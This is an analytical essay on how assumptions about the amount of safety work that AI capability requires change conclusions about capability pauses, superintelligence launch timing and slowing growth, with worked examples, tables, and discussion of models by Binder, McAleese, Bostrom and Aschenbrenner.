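# How Strategic Conclusions about AI Safety Change with the Amount of Safety Work That Capability Requires

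## How the safety work required may depend on AI capability

AI safety research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend and to keep them from causing serious harm. Much of the writing on AI strategy concerns when that research should happen relative to progress in AI, including whether to delay the most powerful systems, whether to build strong models early in order to study them, and which kind of research to fund first. Such advice nearly always depends on an assumption, seldom stated, about how much safety work a more capable system needs. People who think of safety as a problem with a solution will expect the work to end one day, while those who think of it as an ongoing task will expect it to grow for as long as the technology does. The two groups can therefore recommend opposite policies even if they agree on every known fact about AI.

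Let C be the capability of the most advanced AI system at a given moment, and let S be the safety stock, the accumulated safety knowledge and methods that still work on systems of that level. The requirement R(C) is the amount of safety work needed to keep risk acceptable at capability C. The safety margin is S − R(C). Risk is acceptable when this margin is at least zero and unacceptable when it is negative.

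The safety work required depends on how much risk counts as acceptable. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, an essay about dangerous technologies in general, points out that some risk always remains and that further investment reduces it. Each level of risk that a society might tolerate therefore has its own contour line, and R(C) is one of these lines. Cotton-Barratt expects the lines to run close together where people understand a technology well and extra safety mostly means redundancy against accidents. For AI, where nobody knows how hard the problem is, they may lie far apart. Two people who agree about the technology but tolerate different levels of risk could then have very different requirements in mind.

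### Three shapes for the requirement

If the requirement is fixed, the same amount of safety work is enough at every capability level above the point where AI becomes dangerous. If it is proportional, doubling capability doubles the safety work needed. If it is convex, each further step in capability requires a larger increase in safety work than the step before.

Cotton-Barratt approaches the same question by distinguishing kinds of technological problem. Some are "once-and-done", meaning that once someone finds a solution, people can keep applying it at a trivial cost compared with that of the technology. His example is error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. Other problems are ongoing. In computer security, each advance in the underlying infrastructure opens new routes for attack, so defenders never finish. On a graph of S against C, the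 requirement for a once-and-done problem rises and then levels off, as a fixed requirement does, while the requirement for an ongoing problem keeps rising. His sketch doesn't specify how steeply it rises, so the ongoing case could be either proportional or convex.

He also thinks that most real problems, including his own examples, are mixed. Error-correcting codes always reduce efficiency slightly, and individual security holes often have clean fixes even though new ones keep turning up. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives an AI example in which developers might design future agents to explain their reasoning in a form that people can read, but doing so would slow the agents down. Developers would need to find such a design only once, but the slowdown would recur with every use. The same paper recommends research to improve the performance of safe designs, which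 would reduce the recurring part of the requirement.

Models of races between developers have also begun to include a safety requirement that changes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that share a risk of disaster and choose how fast to advance toward a rising safety threshold. In this model, perpetual racing is sustainable when the risk is low but not when it is high.

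A model of risk can also yield a requirement curve. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models catastrophe as a hazard, meaning the current chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Safety knowledge S multiplies the hazard by e^(−S), so every additional 0.69 units halve it. Suppose a system of capability C would carry a hazard h(C) without any safety knowledge, and a regulator tolerates a hazard of at most r. The system must then satisfy h(C)·e^(−S) ≤ r, so the required safety knowledge is R(C) = ln(h(C)/r), or zero if h(C) is already below r.

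In Gan's numerical scenario, just operating the last and strongest model would carry an unprotected hazard of 2.82 a month. That is about 57 times the ceiling of 0.0492, so the model requires about 4.05 units of knowledge, enough to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. The first model, at 0.00235 a month, requires none. Gan takes the underlying judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents the numbers as consequences of those judgments, not as estimates. He also notes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. Without that measurement, nobody can plot R(C) for real AI systems, and the choice among the shapes still rests on argument.

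### A worked example

The numbers in this example are an illustration. They come from no published source and estimate nothing.

Suppose capability (C) and the safety stock (S) both start at zero and rise by one unit a year, so S always equals C. The safety work required could be fixed at 10 units once C reaches 8 (and zero before that), proportional to capability at 1.2C, or convex at 0.1C².

With the fixed requirement, the amount of safety work needed jumps to 10 units at C = 8, when the stock is only 8. The shortfall lasts two years, until both are at 10, and from then on the margin grows by one unit a year. With the proportional requirement, the stock falls short from the beginning, and the gap widens by 0.2 units for each unit of capability. With the convex requirement, the stock is more than sufficient at first. The margin peaks at 2.5 units at C = 5 and disappears at C = 10, after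 which a shortfall grows rapidly. At C = 20 the requirement is 40 and the stock is 20.

With a five-year capability pause at the start, capability stays at zero while safety research continues. The stock of safety work is already 5 when capability begins to rise, so S equals C + 5 at every later level. The table gives the safety margin at several levels of capability.

| Capability C | Fixed, no pause | Fixed, with pause | Proportional, no pause | Proportional, with pause | Convex, no pause | Convex, with pause |
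|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | −1 | 4 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | −2 | 3 | −1.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | −2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | −3 | 2 | −7.5 | −2.5 |
| 25 | 15 | 20 | −5 | 0 | −37.5 | −32.5 |

After the pause, the stock permanently meets the fixed requirement, with 13 units at C = 8 against a need of 10. It meets the proportional requirement until C = 25, where C + 5 equals 1.2C. It meets the convex requirement until C = 5 + √75, or about 13.7, where C + 5 equals 0.1C², instead of until C = 10. The convex shortfall therefore begins in year 18.7 instead of year 10. Five of the extra years are the pause itself, and in the other 3.7 capability rises further but the larger stock is still enough for it.

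The length of pause needed for safe capability therefore differs greatly between curves. If the requirement is fixed, a two-year pause would have been enough, and the remaining three years only add to the margin. If the requirement is 1.2C, each year of pause covers another five units of capability. If it is 0.1C², keeping the margin from going negative before C = 20 takes a pause of 20 years, and doing so before C = 30 takes 60.

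The outcome also depends on the numbers in the requirement, not only on the type of curve. If the proportional requirement had been 0.8C, a stock of safety work growing one for one with capability would have met it without any pause. A mixed requirement of 10 + 0.1C from C = 8 on behaves almost exactly like the fixed one, with a shortfall until C is about 11 and none afterwards. In the long run, the outcome depends on how the slope of the requirement compares with the amount of safety work done per unit of capability. Unlike a gentle proportional requirement, a convex one of this kind has a slope that keeps rising, so it eventually exceeds what any constant rate of work can meet.

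### What a plain pause does on any curve

In every pair of columns in the table, the figure with the pause is five higher than the figure without it. This gap doesn't depend on the numbers chosen for the requirement. Let S₀(C) be the stock that the world would have on reaching capability C without a pause, and let the pause add G units to it. The margin at C is S₀(C) − R(C) without the pause and S₀(C) + G − R(C) with it, so the difference is G. The requirement R(C) cancels because the same system needs the same safety work whether it arrives early or late. The same holds if the requirement curve jumps suddenly or falls.

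The shape of the requirement determines how much more capability the extra stock of safety work can support, but no shape makes a plain pause harmful. A pause may still be insufficient. On the convex curve, a world that must reach C = 20 arrives 15 units short with the pause instead of 20 without it, and anyone who regards all shortfalls as equally fatal will see little value in that improvement.

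"Plain" here means that four conditions hold. After the pause, capability must advance through each level at the same pace as it would have without the pause, alongside the same safety research. What researchers learn during the pause must remain useful later. The safety work required must depend on capability, not the date. Waiting must also have no downsides of its own.

Gan uses nearly the same device, which he calls the "repeated-path benchmark". It assumes that after a pause, the lab resumes the path it would have followed, as a function of capability. Gan does count the danger of waiting, which makes his version a useful check on the simple subtraction. Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead, m the knowledge that a month of pause adds, and w the hazard from each month of waiting. Each month of a short pause then lowers cumulative hazard by about mA − w, where mA is the future danger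 that the new knowledge removes. The formula holds however steeply hazard climbs with capability. If w is zero, the pause lowers risk as long as danger lies ahead and research produces any knowledge.

### What can make a pause harmful

An argument against pausing therefore needs something besides the curve, and the most direct candidate is w, exposure while waiting. The usual terms come from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk builds up with time spent in a dangerous condition, such as operating a powerful model. Step risk is incurred by each advance to a stronger system. Toby Ord calls it transition risk, as *a simple model of agi deployment risk* notes. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, illustrates state risk with asteroids. A collision is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is more time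 for it. The size of a step risk does not generally depend on how long the step takes. A pause in capability therefore suspends AI's step risk while state risk continues to build up.

At the start of Gan's scenario, the cumulative hazard ahead is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A twelve-month pause at that point adds only 0.018 through waiting, because the first model is not very dangerous, and the knowledge gained that year cuts the hazard ahead to 0.493. The chance of catastrophe falls to 40 percent. That figure is an input, because Gan set the productivity of safety research to reproduce the AI Futures Project's own judgment of 40 percent. From month 15.9 of 18, a pause with safety research at its usual level raises the risk, because the current model has become dangerous to operate and little hazard remains for new knowledge to remove.

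Exposure need not come from AI. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to analyses that treat halting technological development as perfectly safe. They argue that if any risky technology already exists, further development can reduce risk by bringing solutions sooner or by making people rich enough to pay for safety. How much this matters for AI depends on how dangerous the present situation is. In his book, Bostrom judges the state risk of the world before advanced AI to be low relative to the step risk from AI. *Superintelligence 27*, from an online reading group on the book, challenges this with the "Great Filter" argument. There are about 10²² detectable stars and no sign of any alien civilisation, so something seems to stop life from spreading, and it might lie ahead of humanity whether or not anyone builds AI. Bostrom's low estimate could therefore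 be wrong, but the argument gives no figure for w, since the obstacle may just as well lie in the distant past.

The benefits lost during a pause don't affect the safety margin, so they have to be considered separately. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the interests of people now alive and notes that about 170,000 of them die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, many of which a well-behaved superintelligence might prevent. At that rate, about 310 million people die in five years. A pause could raise the safety margin by five units at every level of capability and still not be worthwhile to someone who expects AI to save a large share of those lives. That disagreement is about which outcomes to count, so changing how steeply the required safety work rises with capability would not resolve it.

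Catch-up undermines the condition that capability resumes at its old pace. In Gan's scenario, a lab's compute doubles every six months whether or not the lab is developing stronger models. A lab that waits a year has four times as much compute, and could retrace its original path using one eighth of it instead of one half. If the lab keeps using half, it moves about twice as fast at each capability level, because research speed in the scenario grows with the square root of compute.

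If a similar doubling occurs in the worked example, capability rises by two units a year after the five-year pause until it is back on its old schedule. At C = 5 the stock is 7.5, so half of the pause's gain is already gone. At C = 10, in year 10, the stock is 10, the same as without a pause. Complete catch-up alone therefore erases the gain but leaves matters no worse than if there had been no pause. The rebound would do harm only if it carried capability beyond its old schedule or combined with something else.

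Cotton-Barratt allows that some kinds of safety work may only become meaningful above a certain capability level. Suppose that in the example researchers learn nothing while capability is at zero. A pause without catch-up is then useless, since S again equals C on every curve. A pause followed by catch-up at double the pace is harmful. The stock at C = 10 is 5 instead of 10, because the pause came when there was nothing to learn and capability then rose twice as fast through the levels at which researchers could learn. The loss is five units whether the requirement is fixed, proportional or convex.

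The remaining condition concerns transfer, the fraction of safety knowledge that keeps its value when capability rises. In Gan's model, knowledge carried across a capability gain of ΔF retains the fraction e^(−dΔF) of its value, where d measures how quickly it loses value. If half survives every ten units of capability in the worked example, the pause's five units shrink to 2.5 at C = 10 and to 1.25 at C = 20. Poor transfer weakens the case for an early pause. It cannot make the gain negative by itself, but it can in combination with the other drawbacks.

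### The problem of units

So far C has been a number with no defined scale, but the shape of the requirement depends on the scale used. If we instead measure capability as D = C², the convex requirement 0.1C² becomes 0.1D, which is proportional, though nothing about the systems has changed. The acceleration now appears in the growth of capability, which rose by one unit a year in C but runs 1, 4, 9, 16 in D. The shortfall still begins in year 10, now at D = 100, or in year 18.7 with the five-year pause, at D of about 187.

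The same trick straightens any curve that keeps rising, because the requirement itself can always serve as the scale for capability. Calling the requirement "convex" is therefore meaningless without specifying the unit of capability, and AI has no obvious one. Gan's index, for instance, runs from 0 for an AI that fully automates software engineering to 1 for an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but it takes a modelling decision to place a system halfway between them.

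Some conclusions stay the same when the scale changes. A flat stretch of the requirement curve stays flat, so whether the requirement stops growing does not depend on the unit. The first system to lack enough safety work is also the same, and a plain pause still adds to the stock of safety work at every later capability level.

The shape of the safety requirement curve can depend on the unit used to measure capability. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competing developers who divide their computing power between performance and safety. Performance is p = B·X_p^β, where X_p is the compute used for performance, and safety is s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ), where X_s is the compute used for safety. The exponents α and β describe how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, and θ describes how strongly higher performance reduces safety. The paper does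 not draw a requirement curve, but one can be derived from its equations. If s is held constant, safety compute must grow in proportion to p^(θ/α), which is equivalent to X_p^(θβ/α). With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 1, these exponents are 2 and 1, so the requirement is a parabola when plotted against performance and a straight line when plotted against the compute used for performance.

In this model the choice of unit matters for policy. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, a higher price of compute raises the probability of a safe outcome if and only if θ is greater than α/β. This is also the condition for the exponent in X_p^(θβ/α) to be above 1, which makes the safety requirement convex in compute. Returns to scale explain the result. Multiplying both kinds of compute by a factor c multiplies safety by c^(α−θβ), so when θβ exceeds α, increasing both makes systems less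 safe, and a higher price that reduces both makes them safer. Whether this policy helps or harms safety therefore depends on the shape of the curve, unlike the effect of a plain pause. The curve must be plotted against compute to show correctly where the policy's effect reverses. The result rests on numerical solutions for two competing players and on assumed power laws. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that far less research exists on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does.

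Cotton-Barratt's remedy is to measure both axes by inputs. A level of capability then stands for the amount of work one would expect to need to reach it, a level of safety likewise, and both come in a common currency such as dollars or researcher-months. The ratio between them becomes meaningful. He calls it the safety tax: investment in safety as a ratio of investment in capability. (Jensen and colleagues use the phrase differently, for the marginal cost of deploying an aligned AI system over an equivalent unaligned one.)

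If the units of the worked example are equal amounts of spending, the fixed requirement is a tax of 10/C, which falls as capability grows. The proportional requirement is a constant 120 percent, and the convex one is 0.1C, which rises by ten percentage points with each unit of capability. Without a pause, safety spending in the example always equals capability spending, a ratio of 100 percent. The pause raises the accumulated ratio to 1 + 5/C, which falls as capability spending grows and drops below the proportional requirement after C = 25. Cotton-Barratt plots the tax itself against capability, and typically expects it to peak and then fall to a lower long-run level.

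Counting inputs gives the axes a definite meaning but has drawbacks, many of which Cotton-Barratt acknowledges. Cumulative spending combines research, which developers pay for once, with implementation, which they pay for each time they use the method, so the curve depends on how much of each they do. A society that deployed AI a thousand times more widely would have a higher measured requirement even if the scientific problem were the same. Capability and safety are also not single quantities. If progress shifts from one technical paradigm to another, money spent on making the old kind of system safe may do little for the new kind, though it is still included in the total. Money also cannot fully substitute for time, since some things take a while to learn to use or to think through. A hundred researchers working for a month may not replace one researcher working for a hundred months.

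Unlike most technologies, AI can do research itself. Once it does, Cotton-Barratt argues in *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), the effective work that a given investment buys depends on how well AI has automated that kind of work. The necessary safety tax rises if developers automate capability research before safety research, and falls if they automate safety research first. The curve of required safety work, measured in inputs such as researcher-months, can therefore shift as AI capability advances. An estimate that some future system requires a thousand researcher-months is ambiguous unless it specifies which AI tools those researchers will have.

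## Delaying the launch of superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Several published models estimate the best time to launch it, treating its arrival as a single launch that either goes well or ends in catastrophe. In all of them, the chance of catastrophe falls as safety research proceeds, but waiting has downsides. Their estimates of the best delay differ by decades, mainly because they include different downsides. They all assume that the system awaiting launch never becomes harder to make safe, which matters more for the requirement curve than the downsides they include.

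### Background risk against launch risk

Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom lists among the earlier work on the problem, is the simplest of these. It assumes that humanity can build a superintelligent system whenever it chooses. Until it does, it faces a background hazard d, the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. A launch either makes humanity permanently safe or causes its extinction, and the only aim is to maximise the chance of ending up safe.

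Suppose the launch risk starts at p₀ and falls at a constant proportional rate r, so that after T years it is p = p₀e^(−rT). Humanity survives the wait with probability e^(−dT). The chance of a good outcome is therefore

W(T) = e^(−dT) · (1 − p₀e^(−rT)).

Waiting a little longer changes this at a rate of e^(−dT) · [rp − d(1 − p)]. The term rp is the gain from research that turns failed launches into successful ones. The term d(1 − p) is the loss from background catastrophes that strike before a launch that would have gone well. Waiting pays as long as rp is the larger of the two, so the best time to launch is when

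p = d/(d + r).

With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and a launch risk falling at 10 percent a year, the threshold is 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent. If the launch risk starts at 20 percent, it takes about 30 years to fall to that level. An immediate launch has an 80 percent chance of ending well. Waiting 30 years raises that to about 96 percent, after allowing for the 3 percent chance of extinction in the meantime.

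The threshold depends heavily on the background hazard d, which differs among those who might launch. A government that cares only about its own survival, and sees a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war, would launch at a risk of about 9 percent. From the same starting point, it would wait 8 years instead of 30. If safety research achieves nothing, so that r is zero, the threshold rises to 100 percent and the best policy is to launch at once, however dangerous the system is. This follows from the assumption that the background hazard never goes away. Extinction is then eventually certain without a launch, so even a small chance of surviving a launch is better.

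### Estimates of the gain from a year's delay

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, put rough figures on both sides of this comparison. He first estimated the risk if superintelligence arrived that year. With no alignment research, he thought it might be 90 percent or more. Toby Ord's estimate for the whole century in *The Precipice* (2020) was 10 percent, but this assumes a serious effort to reduce the danger. McAleese chose 50 percent, between the two.

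He then guessed that each year of research would remove about one percentage point of the risk, so that solving the problem would take about 50 years. This roughly constant rate is his guess at the combined result of three effects. Progress should slow as researchers finish the easy work, but speed up as more researchers join. Their work should also become more relevant as the launch approaches, because they can be more confident that the first superintelligence will use the techniques they study. He describes these figures as very uncertain, but argues that they only need to be the right order of magnitude, since the risks he compares them with differ by several orders of magnitude.

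McAleese takes his estimates of the other risks from Ord, who gives natural disasters about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century and nuclear war about 1 in 1,000. Adding climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics brings the total for these state risks to about 0.003 percent a year, or about 1/300 of the gain from a year of alignment research. McAleese concludes that if humanity faced only these risks, it could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

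Ord's estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics and from other human-made dangers besides AI, foreseen and unforeseen, add up to about 8 percent for the century, close to his 10 percent for AI. McAleese considers this the best argument for hurrying, because an aligned superintelligence that came first could help humanity through the other dangerous inventions. He leaves open whether this benefit outweighs the research time lost by hurrying.

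Comparing total risks over the century overstates the case for hurrying, because a one-year delay adds only one year of exposure to the other risks. If the 8 percent from those risks is spread evenly over the century, it comes to about 0.08 percentage points a year, a twelfth of what McAleese expects a year of research to remove. Hurrying would make sense only if most of the other risk were concentrated in a few years, for instance because a dangerous biological technology was about to arrive.

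A straight-line fall in risk also leads to a different stopping point from Binder's. With proportional progress, each year of delay removes less launch risk than the one before, until the yearly reduction drops below the background hazard. With a steady reduction of one percentage point a year and a background hazard of 0.08 percent, waiting is worthwhile until the launch risk is gone, so the best delay is the full 50 years. McAleese does not draw this conclusion, because he expects diminishing returns to bring the yearly reduction below the other risks at some point.

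### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom's 2026 paper supports much shorter delays because it counts deaths from ordinary causes during the wait. It uses a person-affecting standard, which considers only people who already exist. An impersonal standard would also count the future generations whose existence depends on the decision. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

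He starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that after a successful launch, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it increases expected years of life when (1 − x) · 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would fall to 33 percent.

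The possibility of waiting for safer systems changes the calculation. Let a = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before the launch and b = 1/1,400 the rate after a successful one. A person's expected remaining years, if the launch comes after T years, are

L(T) = (1 − e^(−aT))/a + e^(−aT) · (1 − p)/b.

The first part counts years lived before the launch, and the second counts years lived after it. Setting the derivative to zero gives a launch threshold of p = (a − b)/(a + r). This is almost Binder's rule, but with a 2.5 percent yearly chance of dying instead of a 0.1 percent chance of extinction. The b term is a small correction for deaths after a successful launch.

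The thresholds below follow from this formula. The delays come from Bostrom's table, with one correction. The table gives 14.3 years for a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, but a reader who rebuilt the model got about 31.4 years, which matches the formula.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch when risk is down to | Delay from 20% risk | Delay from 50% risk | Delay from 80% risk | Delay from 95% risk |
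|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is slow, a year of waiting lowers the risk from launching by less than the risk of dying from ordinary causes that year, so it is better to launch even though the risk is still high. When progress is fast, the risk soon falls to a low threshold, after which further waiting brings little benefit. Intermediate rates of progress give the longest delays. From a starting risk of 50 percent, the formula gives no delay if the risk falls by less than about 2.3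 percent a year, and the longest delay, about 9.6 years, if it falls by 7 or 8 percent a year.

If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by about a tenth each year, the best delay is roughly three decades in Binder's model and eight months in Bostrom's. Both models assume the same technology and the same speed of safety research, so the difference comes entirely from what each counts as a loss.

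Bostrom also varies how people value extra years. If they discount the future at 3 percent a year, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best delay is zero again, and if each additional year of a very long life matters less than the one before, it is 1.1 years. These changes are modest, but the effect can be large when safety progress is slow. With a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, discounting alone raises the best delay from zero to 29 years.

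Medical progress could lengthen the delay even if values stayed the same. If doctors could lower the death rate to b without superintelligence, a − b would be zero, and no launch risk would be worth taking to extend life. When readers raised such alternatives, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make a later launch better for existing people, but added that this progress has so far been slow.

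### Objections to the ethical standard

Much of the published criticism concerns Bostrom's decision to count only existing people. In a newsletter, Haggstrom calls this focus very uncharacteristic of him, because his earlier writing on the well-being of people in the far future helped found longtermism, the view that the long-term future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

In the comments on the online version of Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit argues that the standard leaves out much of what existing people want. Many want their children to have happy lives or the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. An analysis in terms of years and quality of life omits these wishes, so it can be wrong about the interests even of the people it counts. Another reader argues that earlier generations also faced certain death, so by the paper's reasoning they should have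 gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity might well have died out long ago if they had.

Bostrom replies that he would not defend the person-affecting standard as the correct one, all things considered. He sees it as one component of a more plausible view, or as one caucus in a "moral parliament" where rival ethical theories share influence. He also argues that concern for relatives can favor either a later or an earlier launch, since grandparents may want to delay it for their grandchildren's sake while younger people want it sooner for their parents. He thinks governments act more as if they served their present citizens than as if they were neutral between all possible future people. His critic agrees that governments care less about future people, but says this is very different from being indifferent to human extinction so long as everyone now alive is happy.

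That distinction seems right, and it greatly affects the result. The reader who corrected the table also recalculated the delays for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grows from eight months to 11 years, and these people still expect to live about 1,008 more years, down from 1,120. If they would give up half, the delay is at least 28 years in every case Bostrom considers. A short delay is therefore best only on a version of the standard that gives almost no weight to future generations. Bostrom's reply justifies studying that version, but gives little reason to choose the launch date on that basis alone.

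The same reader questions the 97 percent threshold because the calculation uses only the expected number of deaths. A 97 percent chance that everyone dies therefore counts the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people, even though in the second case the survivors could have descendants and carry on much of what people value. Bostrom answers that he meant the threshold to show when a launch increases life expectancy, not how much risk is acceptable. He also sees a possible moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing technology to advance, even if the consequences are equal.

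### When a later launch releases a stronger system

In all these models, launch risk changes with the date only because safety research advances. Even after forty years of capability research, the system available to launch needs no more safety work than it would have needed at the start. The models therefore describe a world where the safety requirement is fixed or where capability stands still.

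A fixed requirement could be realistic. Once a system can overpower humanity, making it more capable may add little danger, and a method that reliably gives it good aims might work just as well on a stronger one. But a stronger system may be harder to supervise and test, and its mistakes may do more damage. In that case, each year of delay adds to the safety stock but also raises the requirement.

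A small extension of Binder's model can include this. It is an illustration that none of these authors gives, and its numbers estimate nothing. Measure safety work so that each unit multiplies launch risk by 1/e, or about 0.37, as Gan does for his hazard. If the safety stock is S, the requirement is R and the acceptable risk is p_A, then

p = p_A · e^(−(S − R)).

If research adds r units of safety work to the stock each year, and the requirement rises by m units each year because the system awaiting launch keeps getting stronger, then launch risk falls at r − m instead of r. This version avoids the problem of choosing units for capability, because m measures only how much extra safety work a year of capability progress creates.

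The next table shows the launch risk after delays of different lengths. The risk starts at 20 percent in every column, and safety research proceeds at 10 percent a year throughout.

| Years of delay | m = 0 | m = 5% | m = 12% | m starts at 0 and rises by 0.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 12.1% | 24.4% | 9.4% |
| 20 | 2.7% | 7.4% | 29.8% | 7.4% |
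| 30 | 1.0% | 4.5% | 36.4% | 9.4% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 2.7% | 44.5% | 20% |

The first column assumes a fixed requirement. If the requirement is proportional and capability rises by equal steps each year, m is constant. Delay then helps if m is below r and harms if it is above r. If m is 5 percent, the launch risk still falls, but more slowly than with a fixed requirement. If m is 12 percent, the risk rises from the first year, and a 30-year delay reduces the overall chance of a good outcome from 80 percent to about 62 percent. With a fixed requirement, the same delay raises that chance to 96 percent.

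As m increases, the best delay first lengthens and then drops to zero. Binder's threshold becomes d/(d + r − m). With a background hazard of 0.1 percent, the best delay is 30 years when m is zero, 46 years when it is 5 percent and 79 years when it is 9 percent. It drops to zero when m reaches about 9.6 percent, because the launch risk is still falling but too slowly to make up for the background hazard. A rising requirement has the same effect as slower safety research, so the pattern matches Bostrom's table, where the longest delays also go with intermediate progress.

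How early this reversal comes depends on how much is lost by waiting. Under Bostrom's person-affecting standard, the benefits of delay only narrowly exceed the losses even when the requirement is fixed. For a risk of 20 percent that would otherwise fall by a tenth each year, an m of about 0.9 percent is enough to make an immediate launch best. In McAleese's linear version, if research removes one percentage point of launch risk a year and stronger systems add more than one, delay increases the risk.

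With a convex requirement, m grows, as in the last column. Launch risk falls while m is below 10 percent, reaches its minimum of 7.4 percent in year 20, and returns to its starting level by year 40. Once the background hazard is included, the best time to launch is after about 17.5 years, and a delay of more than about 38 years is worse than none. Two people who accept this curve could still disagree about "delay" if one means ten years and the other fifty.

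How fast capability grows matters as much as the shape of the curve. If capability doubles at regular intervals, a safety requirement proportional to capability also rises by larger amounts each year, and m grows as it does in the convex case. Anyone who argues that delay will become harmful therefore needs to show how the requirement rises over time, which the curve alone does not show.

The assumption of a single launch is also harder to defend if the amount of safety work required keeps rising with capability. In these models, a successful launch ends the danger. But if developers go on to build stronger successors, the safety work that was enough for the first superintelligence won't be enough for its successors, unless the first one does the remaining safety work itself.

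### Launch delay and capability pause

If a later system needs so much more safety work that waiting increases the risk, that is a reason to launch at once only if capability has to keep rising during the wait. In a capability pause, the system that people eventually launch is no stronger than the one they could have launched at the start. R therefore stays constant, m is zero whether the requirement curve is flat, proportional or convex, and launch risk follows the first column of the table. With the 12 percent requirement and the same background hazard, 30 years of launch delay reduce the chance of a good outcome to 62 percent, while 30 years of capability pause raise it to 96 percent.

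The advice to "delay superintelligence until it is safe" could thus mean either of two policies. A law that forbids companies to release superintelligence but lets them keep training stronger models imposes a launch delay, while a limit on the capability of any model they train imposes a capability pause. A steep requirement counts against a launch delay and in favour of a capability pause. The ambiguity does little harm if the requirement is fixed, since m is then zero.

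A launch delay could still be the better policy if rising capability made safety research much more productive. McAleese gives some reasons to expect this. Stronger models are closer to the techniques of the final system, and they may understand instructions better and behave more robustly. Suppose research reduces launch risk at rate r_D during a launch delay and at a lower rate r_P during a capability pause. The launch delay reduces risk faster only if r_D − r_P is greater than m. If r_D is 10 percent and m is 5 percent, the pause is better as long as research on the frozen models removes more than 5 percent of the risk a year. McAleese's one point a year is a guess at the combined effect, so it doesn't show which policy is better.

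An intended capability pause could also turn out to be closer to a launch delay. Bostrom warns that hardware and algorithms might keep improving while AI development is paused, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. Then m is zero during the pause, but much of the increase in the requirement comes at the end. McAleese adds that cheaper hardware would allow more groups to build superintelligence, including some with no money for a safety team. Launch risk could then rise even if the first system were no stronger than before.

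The effect of a pause also depends on which developers it covers. In one of Bostrom's examples, a leading developer holds back a nearly finished system and uses its lead to take extra precautions. That developer's capability pause ends when a competitor catches up, which he thinks would currently take a few months. He also worries that a ban could push development into secret programmes or less cooperative countries. The developers who obeyed would have stopped at a fixed level of capability, but the first superintelligence would come from a developer who had not stopped, and its safety requirement would have kept rising during the ban.

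## Slowing technological progress as a whole

Launch-date models treat superintelligence as a single event that humanity can bring forward or put off. Economists who study growth usually assume instead that technology advances continuously and creates dangers along the way, and that society buys more safety as it grows richer. The policy they consider is a general slowdown, which also holds back safety technology.

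The main models of this kind come from *Existential Risk and Growth*. Aschenbrenner wrote the first version alone in 2019. Trammell and Aschenbrenner replaced its model with a simpler one in December 2024 and revised the paper again a year later. All three versions conclude that faster growth often makes long-run survival more likely.

### How danger and safety grow with the economy

The 2019 economy has two sectors. One makes consumption goods, and the other makes safety goods such as pollution controls, nuclear treaties and protective equipment for laboratories. The hazard is

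δ = k · Q^ε · H^(−β),

where Q is total consumption, H is the total output of safety goods and k is a constant. The exponent ε says how fast danger grows with consumption and the technology behind it, and β says how well safety spending reduces it. In Aschenbrenner's simulation ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3, so doubling consumption raises the hazard by 32 percent, while doubling safety output lowers it by 19 percent.

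Aschenbrenner's equation implies a requirement curve, though he does not draw one. To keep the hazard at a tolerated level r when consumption is Q, society needs an amount of safety H = (k/r)^(1/β) · Q^(ε/β). This requirement is proportional to consumption if ε equals β, and convex if ε is larger. With the simulation's values, each doubling of consumption requires about 2.5 times as much safety. Aschenbrenner thinks the requirement is probably convex, because the danger from technology seems to have grown over the past century even though the share of output spent on safety has apparently risen. He says he found no good data on safety spending.

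If society devotes a fixed share of its workers and scientists to safety, Q and H grow at the same rate. With a convex requirement, the hazard then rises without limit, and catastrophe is certain. But a richer society can raise the share, and in the model it moves workers and scientists from consumption to safety until safety output grows fast enough to reduce the hazard.

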